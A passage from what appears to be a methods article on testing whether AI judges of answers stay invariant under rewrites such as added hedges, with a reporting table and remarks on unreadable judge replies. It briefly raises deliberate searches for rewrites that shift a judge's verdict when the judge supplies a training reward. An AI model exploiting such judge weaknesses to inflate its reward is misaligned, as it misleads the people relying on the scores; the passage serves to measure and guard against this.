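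| Rewrite families | Results for each kind of change, with true and false items separate | "I'm not sure, but" and "It is possible that" as two families |
| Verification | Who checked the rewrites, what they decided and how many they rejected | Three annotators judge whether the correct verdict has changed, without knowing which text is the rewrite |
| Repetition noise | How often verdicts change when the originals go in again | Two gradings of every original with the same settings |
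| Tolerance | The largest acceptable effect, fixed in advance, and the reason for it | 5 points, because more than 6 could reverse systems 4 points apart in accuracy and 50 points apart in hedging |
| Sensitivity | How often the verdict changes when it should, on the same items | One date, name or number altered in each claim |

Chen and colleagues commit to never reporting a judge's sensitivity without its invariance, and the reverse rule is equally useful. If the metric will supply a training reward, the report should also give the largest shift that a deliberate search found and how long the search ran.

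Yang and colleagues would also log replies that the scoring program could not read. In their experiment with debating judges, the program counted an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A, and they did not keep the records needed to tell how often this happened. In an invariance test, a rewrite that made a judge's replies harder for the program to read could change the recorded verdict without changing the judge's assessment of the answer.
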